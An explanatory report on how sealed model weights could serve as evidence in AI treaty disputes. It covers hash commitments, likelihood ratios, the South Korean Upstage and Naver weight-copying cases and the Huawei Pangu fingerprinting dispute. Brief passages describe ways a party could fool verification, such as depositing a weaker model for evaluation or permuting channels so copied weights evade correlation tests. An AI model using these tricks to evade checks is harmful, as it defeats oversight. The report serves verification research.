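# What unsealed model weights could prove about a suspected AI treaty violation

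## What inspectors would receive, and what they would have to prove

Model weights are the numbers that determine what an AI model does. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can have hundreds of billions of them, and its developer sets them through an automated process called training. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how much computation developers may use in training, what data they may use, and what abilities they may train for. If one party to such a treaty accused another of cheating, inspectors could open and examine a sealed copy of the accused party's weights that a third party had held in escrow. No treaty in force provides for such an inspection, and none has taken place.

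### What is in the file

A weights file consists mostly of matrices (large tables of numbers), each with a name and a shape. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and one matrix has a row for every token in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 8,000 numbers for each, that matrix holds 800 million weights. Most of the other weights belong to the model's layers, often dozens of them, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. An inspector can therefore read the number of layers, their width, the vocabulary size and the total number of weights from the file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk.

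A weights file does not contain the training text, the training code, or any record of which chips were used and for how long. It may carry a date, but whoever writes the file can set the date to anything. Most of what a treaty would limit is among this missing information. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes data, algorithms and computing hardware as three inputs to an AI model. The weights are the output, and an inspector would have to infer the inputs from them.

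Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, starts with the weights set to random numbers. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It may repeat this over trillions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which engineers count in FLOP. The random start is useful to inspectors because two developers who pretrain the same design on the same text from different random starts end up with different weights. A close numerical match between two models therefore calls for an explanation.

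Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, partly to guard against crashes. Unlike the final checkpoint alone, a series of checkpoints records some of the path that training took.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on far less data, to make it follow instructions or to add a skill. It tends to change the weights only a little. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This can transfer abilities without copying any weights, and the second model's weights need not resemble the first's.

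### Where the proposal stands

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that would have governments give model weights to inspectors. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get approval before starting them. For these monitored runs, a party "will provide checkpoints of the model to the CTB upon request". The CTB, or Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate inspections. The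 clause also covers the final trained model.

The clause applies only to runs that a party has declared, while the worst accusations would concern undeclared runs. For those, the draft relies on chip monitoring, intelligence work and challenge inspections, which the treaty's governing council would have to approve. Article IV also bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of the training facility, and it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that nobody has written yet. So it is unclear where inspectors would hold a checkpoint, or whether they could keep one. They would have more than the weights to work from, though, because the party would already have shown them the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute.

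If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version with a different disclosure rule. The agency would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, and would then give every party "sufficient information to determine whether a violation occurred". Inspectors would therefore need evidence that other governments, including some friendly to the accused, could assess for themselves.

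Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose a compute limit because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors with the finished weights can run the model and test its abilities directly, but by then the model already exists. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the more general point that finding a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to be a warning. Checkpoints from the middle of a run would partly solve this problem if inspectors asked for them in time.

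Scher and colleagues say the political will to adopt their agreement does not exist. The United States and China are due to begin government talks on AI safety following their May 2026 summit, although according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome and Washington had issued no parallel statement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper from late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It is also undecided who would do the inspecting. AMC Insights (2026), using a dataset of treaty inspection arrangements, reports that bilateral treaties use party-on-party inspectors, meaning each state inspects the other, 95% of the time. A US-Chinese treaty of this kind would give each country's officials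 access to the other's model weights, which is a strong reason to want a neutral third party to hold the sealed copy.

Inspectors may also be unable to understand what is in the file. In its June 2025 science brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called the techniques for understanding models from the inside "currently inadequate to reliably verify the inner workings" of frontier systems to other parties. The board was more hopeful about verifying how much compute a developer has and how it is allocated, where the hardware is, and where training data came from. How much the limits on understanding models matter depends on the accusation. An inspector can show that one model is a copy of another by comparing their weights without knowing what any of them do, but showing that a model has no hidden objective would require something close to the understanding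 that the board found missing.

### Five accusations

A dispute under an AI treaty could raise at least five accusations. For each, the useful question is what evidence for or against it an inspector might find in the weights.

| Accusation | Finding that would count for it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model descends from another party's weights, and its owner did not declare this | Its numbers match the other model's far more closely than unrelated models match each other | The match is no closer than between unrelated models |
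| Training used more compute than the limit | The model is too large or too capable for the compute its owner declared | Size and ability fit the declared run, and intermediate checkpoints fit it as well |
| Training used forbidden data | The model reproduces long, distinctive passages of that data | The model shows no more familiarity with the data than models that never saw it |
| The model has a forbidden capability | The model performs the forbidden task | The model keeps failing after skilled testers have tried hard to bring the ability out |
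| The owner fine-tuned the model in secret | The weights differ from the declared checkpoint, or a trigger brings out undeclared behaviour | The weights are identical to a declared checkpoint that inspectors trust |

These findings vary greatly in strength. If a model performs a forbidden task in front of inspectors, that more or less settles the matter. Surprising capability for the declared compute is weaker evidence, because the developer may have found a more efficient training method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year, so an inspector whose benchmark is two years out of date could be wrong about the compute by a factor of nine.

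The accusations also overlap. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training makes a large secret fine-tune a compute violation as well. To prove that violation, inspectors would have to show that the change to the weights took more computation than the treaty allows, and a small change in the weights is a poor guide to how much computation produced it. Distillation does not fit neatly under any one accusation. A treaty might forbid it as a form of undeclared derivation, but a comparison of weights could find no sign of it.

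### How much a positive test proves

Most of the findings in the table are matters of degree, so an inspector needs a way to say how strong they are. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the accusation is true than if it is false.

Suppose a test flags 90% of violators and 5% of compliant parties. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 divided by 5, or 18. If the chance of a violation before the test was 10%, based on other evidence, the odds were 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies those odds by 18, giving 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. The probability that the accused party cheated is then about 67%.

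Suppose there are 1,000 accusations like this one, and the party cheated in 100 of them. The test flags 90 of the parties that cheated, but also 45 of the 900 that complied. A third of the 135 positive results are therefore false alarms, so the probability that a flagged party cheated is about 67%, which is lower than many people expect. A negative result is stronger evidence, because only 10 of the 865 cleared parties cheated, or about 1.2%.

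The probability assigned to a violation before the test matters as much as the test itself. If it had been 1%, the same positive result would have raised it to only about 15%; if it had been 50%, to about 95%. Two governments with different intelligence about the accused party can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same laboratory report shows cheating. A second positive result from a test with the same error rates would raise the 67% to 97%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, and two tests run on the same file may well fail for the same reason.

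To reach 99% certainty from a single test, starting from the same 10%, the parties would need a likelihood ratio of about 890. For a test that catches 90% of violators, this means a false positive rate of roughly one in a thousand. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 innocent models without one false alarm, but Scher and colleagues put the number of large models, those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. If a test cleared 100 innocent models without error, inspectors could conclude only that its false positive rate is probably below 3%. Tests of common origin are somewhat easier to validate, since 100 models make 4,950 pairs, although pairs that share a model are not independent. For other tests, inspectors would have to measure error rates on small models and hope that those rates also hold for large ones.

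The 90% figure also may not hold for a real violator, because researchers would have measured it on violators they created themselves, who were probably not trying to beat that test. A state that knows how the test works can practise against it.

### Presence, absence and acceptable doubt

Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetry in all verification. A state can easily show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one is much harder and may take a large body of evidence of different kinds. They list three ways inspectors cope with this: building the process around what the state has declared, looking separately for omissions and inconsistencies in its declarations, and exploiting the fact that some inputs are finite. If a state has a known stock of chips, every chip-hour it accounts for is one it cannot have used for a secret run.

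Escrowed weights help mainly with checking declared models. Inspectors can study the sealed file for as long as the treaty allows, but their findings apply only to that model and cannot rule out a second one on an undeclared server. Proving a negative about a single file is sometimes easy. If inspectors trust a reference checkpoint and the suspect file matches it bit for bit, nobody has fine-tuned that file since the checkpoint. No comparably simple test can show that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

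Some doubt will remain, and governments usually have to decide how much is tolerable, as they did in the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors into the Soviet Union. According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, Washington suggested 20 on-site inspections in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often held that three a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy's officials disagreed among themselves about the right number. In July 1963 Khrushchev refused inspections altogether, and the treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but not underground.

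Daley saw both the three and the seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Technical evidence narrows the range, because instruments have detection limits and false alarms have measurable rates, but politicians choose a point within it. They would also have to judge what the 67% in the example above justifies. It might be ample grounds for demanding a party's training logs but far too little for sanctions. A treaty could set such thresholds before anyone knows whom they will hurt.

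### What a hash commitment adds

The accused party could swap the file, and a hash commitment guards against this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters whether the file is a single page or a terabyte of weights. Changing one weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the general method, in which a party commits to a message now and reveals it later. A developer can use it to bind itself to a model or a set of training data without revealing either. This suits a treaty well because the party can give inspectors the fingerprint at once and keep the weights secret until there is a dispute.

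If the fingerprint matches when the file is opened, inspectors know that the file has not changed since the deposit. The match also narrows down one of the missing dates, because it shows that the model existed by the day they received the fingerprint.

A matching hash would not show inspectors that the party actually ran the deposited model. A party could deposit a weak, compliant model and use a stronger one every day, and the hash would still match. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research raises this risk for model evaluations, where a state might substitute a weaker model. It suggests running evaluations on secure hardware that confirms the code and weights are the same as in training or deployment, but warns that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. Inspectors could also re-run part of the recorded work and check whether the deposited model reproduces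 it.

Cryptographers treat identifying a model and proving that it produced a given answer as separate problems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one procedure for producing a model's fingerprint and another for proving that a particular answer to a particular query came from the model with that fingerprint. The second procedure must be repeated for each answer being checked. A treaty that collected only fingerprints would lack the proofs needed to link answers to a model.

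A hash mismatch can mislead too. Developers often run a compressed copy of a model, with every weight rounded to fewer digits. The rounded file has a different hash, although it comes directly from the original and behaves almost identically. To find out whether two files with different hashes share an origin, inspectors have to compare the weights directly.

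## South Korea's national AI project: two accusations of copied weights

The closest precedent for such a comparison comes from South Korea. In January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT was paying five teams to build national AI models, on condition that they trained them from scratch. That month, outsiders accused two of the teams of building on Chinese weights. Both accusations relied on numerical comparisons of weights files that anyone could download. One accusation failed within three days, and the other ended in the team's elimination.

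### What the project required

*Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) puts the budget of the Independent AI Foundation Model project at 1.46 trillion won (about a billion US dollars). The ministry chose the five teams in August 2025 and planned to narrow them down through evaluations every six months. It wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. It also wanted protection in case American or Chinese companies suddenly raised their prices or withdrew their licences, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. The government therefore cared where the weights came from as well as how well the models performed.

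The project notice, which Digital Today quotes, called for a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to pretraining. It excluded any "derivative model developed through overseas model fine-tuning". A treaty might contain a similar rule about a model's lineage, but here the penalty was the loss of a subsidy.

### A cosine similarity of 0.99

On 30 December 2025 Upstage, a South Korean startup, presented Solar Open 100B, a language model with 100 billion weights. Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the AI company Sionic AI, claimed it was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence came from the models' normalisation weights.

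Both models represent each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, as it passes through the layers. At two points in every layer, the model rescales this vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned normalisation weight. The weights at each point therefore form a vector of 4,096 entries too. Developers usually start them all at 1, and most stay positive through training.

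Ko compared these vectors by their cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Ko's original analysis found a similarity of 0.99 between Solar Open and GLM, according to Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, although Korean news reports put it at 96.8%.

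A score of 0.99 sounds like a near-perfect match, but vectors made up of positive numbers always score high. Take two vectors with four entries each:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)
b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

The variations in a and b are uncorrelated. Where a is above its average, b is above its own average only half the time. Yet the products of their matching entries add up to 1.21 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 4.00, and each vector has a squared length of 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.04 = 0.99. It is this high because both vectors consist mostly of the same part, the number 1 repeated four times.

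Subtracting each vector's average, which is 1 in both cases, removes it:

a′ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)
b′ = (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1)

The products now sum to 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. This centred version is called the Pearson correlation. Centring can even make a high similarity negative. In an example from Sionic AI, the similarity between two vectors drops from 0.96 to −0.60.

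The general relation between the two measures shows when the raw cosine is safe to use. If the vectors have averages m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂ (the typical distance of an entry from the average) and a centred correlation r, then

cos = (m₁m₂ + r s₁s₂) / √((m₁² + s₁²)(m₂² + s₂²))

With no correlation and a spread one tenth the size of the average, the formula gives 1 / 1.01, or 0.99. With a spread of 23% of the average, it still gives 0.95. Ko had picked one of the few places in a language model where the cosine is badly misleading. In most of a model's large matrices, the averages are close to zero, so the formula reduces to r and the two measures agree.

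### Control pairs

Even without knowing this formula, someone could have caught the error by running the same test on models whose relationship was already known. Sionic AI later did so and withdrew its conclusion. It used INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, as a known descendant, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which also has vectors of 4,096 entries, as an unrelated model.

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Centred correlation |
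|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | In dispute | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The 0.95 for Solar Open and GLM is an average over layers, and the best-matching layer reached 0.99. On the measure Ko used, Solar Open looked more like Microsoft's model than like GLM, its supposed source. Every pair in the table scored at least 0.95, whether or not the models were related. The likelihood ratio of a high score was therefore close to 1, so a high score was almost no evidence of copying.

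The centred figures separate the pairs cleanly. Two unrelated vectors of 4,096 entries will usually show a correlation of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, by chance, so an inspector should expect values like 0.01 and 0.02 when no weights were copied.

Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If one model came from the other, layer 10 of Solar Open should resemble layer 10 of GLM more than it resembles layer 30. The centred correlation averaged 0.013 for layers with the same number and 0.011 for mismatched layers, which is no real difference. The mismatched layers serve as a control that doesn't require a third model.

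The correlation of 1.00 for INTELLECT-3 would not show how well the signal survives further training if the model's developer had left the normalisation weights untouched during fine-tuning. Sionic AI checked this and found that fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of these weights in the first three layers and about 0.1% in the deepest ones. The changes were tiny, averaging around 0.0005 in the first layer.

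So the centred test still works after light fine-tuning, at least in this one case, but a single derived pair can't show whether it works after heavy retraining. The test raised no false alarms on the two unrelated pairs, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 78%. The test is convincing because of the argument from chance correlation, but it would still have been worth running it on a few dozen more public models.

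A low score is also weaker evidence of innocence than a high score is of guilt, because someone who has copied a model can renumber its 4,096 channels in the same way throughout the network. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but the centred correlation between them drops to about zero. There is some evidence against simple renumbering here, because it leaves a vector's average unchanged, and Solar Open's normalisation weights averaged 0.3 to 0.4 against about 1.0 for GLM. But a copier could also rescale these weights and compensate in the matrices that follow. Sionic AI itself concluded that normalisation weights alone cannot establish whether one model derives from another, and recommended published fingerprinting methods that use more of the model. Formal tests of common origin have to allow for such disguises.

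### Upstage's training records

Upstage answered Ko the day after his post. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government while about 2,000 others watched a livestream. According to KoreaTechDesk, he described three months of training from random weights and showed curves in which the model's loss started high and gradually fell as its test scores rose.

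The loss at the start of training can help show whether a model began with random weights or copied ones. Loss measures prediction error. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model with random weights gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 tokens, so if it started with random weights, its loss should have begun near ln 196,000, which is about 12.2. A copy of a trained model would normally start far lower because it can already predict text, though giving it a new vocabulary would raise the loss for a while.

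Kim made two further arguments that were weaker than they sounded. He correctly pointed out that the normalisation weights are only about 0.0004% of the model (two vectors of 4,096 entries in each of 48 layers, or some 393,000 weights out of 100 billion). He then said that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, but Ko's comparison covered only the normalisation weights, so it could not show this.

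The other argument concerned the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Solar Open shared about 80,000 tokens with the other model's vocabulary of 150,000. Kim put the overlap at 41% and said tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70%. However, the shared tokens make up 53% of the other model's vocabulary, which is the smaller of the two. More importantly, a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and keep most of its other weights, so a new vocabulary is weak evidence of where those weights came from.

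Ko apologised on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. He said he had thought it right to alert the public quickly, before checking further, because the model was a matter of national discussion. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* dates the apology to 2 January and quotes him accepting that the cosine similarity of layer values could hardly establish whether two models share weights.

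According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Ko had meanwhile claimed in a follow-up post that Solar Open seemed to use most of GLM's training code, and that developers who do this customarily credit the source. Upstage replied that major developers do not publish their training code, so nobody outside could reuse it. Comparing weights is little help here, since two runs of the same code from different random starts produce different weights. Later that month, the ministry's evaluators faulted Upstage's model for failing to reference open-source models, but did not disqualify the team for it.

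The control pairs discredited Ko's evidence but could not show where Solar Open's weights had come from, so Upstage needed its training records. How convincing those records are depends on how hard they would be to forge. Anyone could draw a loss curve, but a series of checkpoints leading from random numbers to the finished model is much harder to fake, because somebody can test whether each checkpoint leads to the next. People at a one-day briefing could not run that test on three months of training.

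Records kept with an outside company help establish when a model was trained. Upstage logged its experiments with software from Weights & Biases. *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model*, a Weights & Biases marketing page for that software, says that every training run had a time stamp. The idea is sound, and a treaty could get more from it by having developers deposit a hash of each checkpoint with a third party during training. A developer accused in January could then prove that its half-trained model already existed in November.

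### Naver's borrowed encoder

Soon after the Solar Open dispute ended, developers turned their attention to Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company. Its entry, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, processed images with a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. Lee reports that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98% with those of an encoder from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

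Here the centred measure agreed with the raw one, so the match could not be a quirk of positive numbers. Independent training is not a plausible explanation for a centred correlation of 0.99 across an encoder. Naver did not dispute the match. The company told Asia Business Daily that it had "strategically adopted a proven external encoder". It compared the encoder to an optic nerve that passes signals to a brain, and said the brain was entirely its own. It also said that it had its own vision technology, called VUClip, and that large technology companies routinely reuse standard components.

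The admission settled the main factual question, but accounts still conflicted over whether Naver had changed the encoder's weights. Officials described the encoder as frozen, meaning that Naver had kept Qwen's weights unchanged. A later Digital Today article quotes a project manager at a government research-funding institute as saying Naver had used it "in a frozen state as is". However, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the technical report by Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Team, states that the encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that the model could learn to recognise Korean landmarks and read dense Korean script.

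The reported similarity favours Naver's version. A frozen copy would match the original except for rounding, giving a cosine of 1.0000. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9951 differ by about a tenth of their length, far more than rounding would cause. If the published figure covers the whole encoder, somebody had trained it further. Comparing weights can reveal such details when officials and developers give conflicting accounts.

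The weights also cleared up an ambiguity in Naver's own description. The passage on the encoder says that the model adopts Qwen's *architecture*, meaning its design. The ministry allowed teams to borrow designs but objected to the use of trained weights. A reader of that passage could easily have missed that Naver had also taken Qwen's trained weights, but comparing the two files made this obvious.

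A comparison of whole models might well have missed the match. Nobody has shown that the language part of Naver's model came from Qwen, and an average over all the weights would have diluted a strong match in one component. Inspectors looking for borrowed weights would have to check a model part by part, and they would need a copy of the right source for each part. Getting the source was easy in this case because Qwen's weights are public. If the source were another laboratory's unpublished model, inspectors could not make the comparison unless that laboratory had also deposited its weights.

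### The ministry's ruling

The ministry announced its results on 15 January. Only NC AI scored too low to advance, but the ministry also eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the ministry judged independence from technical, policy and ethical perspectives. The technical criterion required a team to train its model from start to finish with its own architecture, data and learning process, though it could use open-source tools. The policy criterion required that no foreign licence be able to restrict the model's use. The ethical criterion required teams to be open about their sources and comply with open-source licences.

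These standards are broad, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a borrowed encoder breaches them. The ministry avoided that argument by setting a minimum condition. A team could use open-source components, but it had to reset the weights to their initial values and train them again. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that the ministry would have needed to see "concrete, demonstrable efforts to completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with the team's own data. Naver had not done this, so the dispute over whether it had frozen the encoder or trained it further made no difference to the result.

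Upstage had met the same condition, which Naver's encoder could not meet. Lee reports that during the Solar Open dispute, the ministry said it would accept a model as trained from scratch if its weights began as random numbers and somebody had verified the full training log and checkpoints.

Ten outside experts had reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs. None of the accounts of the ruling mention the panel comparing weights itself, and in Naver's case it may not have needed to. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Ryu said at the briefing that the technical report had mentioned the encoders. The comparison by outside developers made the matter public and drew an admission, but a careful reader with access to the logs might have reached the same conclusion without it. The panel also had to work quickly, since the ministry had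 scheduled the whole evaluation of five models for 5 to 15 January.

Whether Naver had fair warning is less clear. Ryu said that the guidelines contained relevant examples, that officials had explained the requirement at information sessions, and that as far as he knew Naver had never asked about encoders. Lee found that the detailed guidelines focused on the main body of the model and left room for interpretation on components such as encoders. Naver sent an explanation arguing that the encoder was a minor part of its entry, but the ministry disregarded it because the evaluation had already begun. The company accepted the decision and did not appeal.

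Academics disagreed about the rule. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University calls the ruling predictable, given that the government wanted AI for critical infrastructure without technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University sees no need to insist on training from scratch if the developer has the right to modify and run the model independently. Naver might have passed this test, but weights would be almost useless for applying it because the result depends on the terms of a licence.

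Treaty drafters would face the same choice. A ban on "derivative models" would lead to arguments about how much borrowing is too much. A ban on starting any component from another party's trained weights is cruder, but inspectors can check it, and it gives the accused party less to dispute. It will sometimes catch a developer who has borrowed something trivial. To reduce this problem, a treaty could exempt small components, provided that it defines them in advance.

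Other features of the Korean case would be harder to reproduce in a treaty dispute. Upstage had strong reasons to open its logs, since it wanted the government's chips and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government accused of breaking a treaty might regard the same records as state secrets. The weights were also public, so other researchers could challenge Ko's analysis within a day. If only a small team of inspectors could open a sealed file, a mistake like his might go unnoticed for much longer. The inspectors should choose their control models before opening the file and let experts from both sides see the results for every control.

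### The second evaluation

After the January ruling, the ministry promised to consult academics and industry and to make the from-scratch standard more specific. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ministry was considering graded scores for independence. Some months later, Digital Today found that the teams were still waiting and had begun developing their next models without knowing whether particular components would break the rules. A ministry official maintained that the minimum standard was already public.

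The ministry announced the second set of results on 18 August 2026. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) describes the same scoring structure as before, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the expert review and 25 for users' opinions. The main addition was a panel of 200 members of the public, 185 of whom responded. The report mentions no new test of where a model's weights came from.

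Motif Technologies, which had joined the competition after the first round, was eliminated this time because evaluators found its model less useful in practice, not because it lacked independence. The company had won praise for designing its own architecture and tokenizer from scratch, and its model had the highest score of the four on a major independent benchmark. That score had raised some suspicion, but *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry's review found no evidence that the model had simply learned the test through memorisation or overfitting.

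Two days after the announcement, *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* (Kim, 2026) reported calls from the AI industry for the ministry to disclose who had carried out the expert review and by what criteria. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reported the ministry's reply that it had drawn up the criteria with the four teams and that none had objected. That may be enough for a national competition, but under a treaty, governments that had no part in the inspection would also have to be able to check the reasoning.

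## The Pangu and Qwen dispute, and tests of common origin

Six months before the Solar Open false alarm, a similar accusation in China ended without an apology or an admission. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE. According to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025), a study posted on the code-sharing site GitHub on 4 July alleged that the model bore a striking resemblance to Qwen-2.5 14B, a much smaller model from Alibaba.

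In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, part of each layer consists of several parallel networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. A developer can turn an ordinary model into an MoE model by copying parts of it to form the experts and then training it further, which engineers call upcycling. Huawei's accusers claimed that the company had done this. An upcycled model has a different shape from its source, so they needed a measure that did not require matching the two files number by number.

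### The spread of the attention weights

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the paper behind the accusation, used the attention matrices. Attention is the part of each layer that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, and it has four matrices, called query, key, value and output. The method has three steps:

1. For each layer, compute the standard deviation of all the numbers in the query matrix. A model with 48 layers gives a list of 48 standard deviations.
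2. Do the same for the key, value and output matrices, and rescale each list to an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If the two models differ in depth, stretch the shorter list by interpolation.
3. Compute the centred correlation between the two models' lists for each type of matrix.

For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations were 0.867 (query), 0.928 (key), 0.939 (value) and 0.973 (output), an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models known to derive from others, including a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. Each derived model's curves stayed close to those of its source.

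Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training anyone else's model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code from other language models, with the copyright notices in place, according to *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025). Neither account mentions training logs or intermediate checkpoints, which Upstage later used to defend itself. The accusers' analysis disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

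The correlation of 0.927 did not settle the dispute because nobody knew how often unrelated models would score that high. The measure is centred, which avoids the mistake in the Solar Open case, but a shared trend can also produce a misleadingly high score. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 4, 5) have a centred correlation of 0.99 because both rise. If the spread of the weights tends to change with depth in the same way across many models, lists from unrelated models will correlate too. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so 48 layers provide less information than 48 independent measurements would.

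One step in the paper's argument is also circular. Pangu's documentation describes training on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues cite the surviving match as evidence that their fingerprint withstands training on that scale. The match supports this only if Pangu came from Qwen, which is what the match is meant to show.

### Unrelated models that also score 0.927

A year later, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran the accusers' measure on many more pairs of models while developing their own method. They did not test Pangu, but their results provide the missing controls.

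| Pair | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B | In dispute | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | Unrelated | 0.931 |
| Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Unrelated | 0.956 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | Same developer and recipe, different size | 0.984 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | Fine-tuned from it | 0.999 |

Of 27 unrelated pairs, 13 scored above 0.8 and five scored 0.927 or more. If inspectors used Pangu's score of 0.927 as the cutoff, the false positive rate would be about 19%. This estimate is rough, because the 27 pairs come from only eight models and all five high scores involve either Mistral or DeepSeek. Even if every upcycled model scored at least 0.927, such a score would be only 5.4 times as likely for an upcycled model as for an unrelated one. An inspector who had put the chance of copying at 10% would raise it to about 38% after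 seeing that score.

The accusers' measure does have strengths. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) tested it on a public benchmark called LeaFBench, where it found 99.2% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since all 20 of their fine-tuned pairs scored at least 0.997 and no other pair exceeded 0.986. A cutoff of 0.99 would have sorted every pair correctly and also cleared Pangu.

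It is unclear whether that verdict would be right. Thirteen trillion tokens of further training might well pull a true descendant's score down to 0.927, and one known upcycled pair is too little evidence to establish how far scores fall. The two Llama-2 models suggest an innocent explanation, since a similar design and training recipe can also produce a high score. Huawei had admitted to borrowing code. The published correlation can't distinguish a borrowed recipe from borrowed weights, which was the question in dispute.

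### The Stanford independence test

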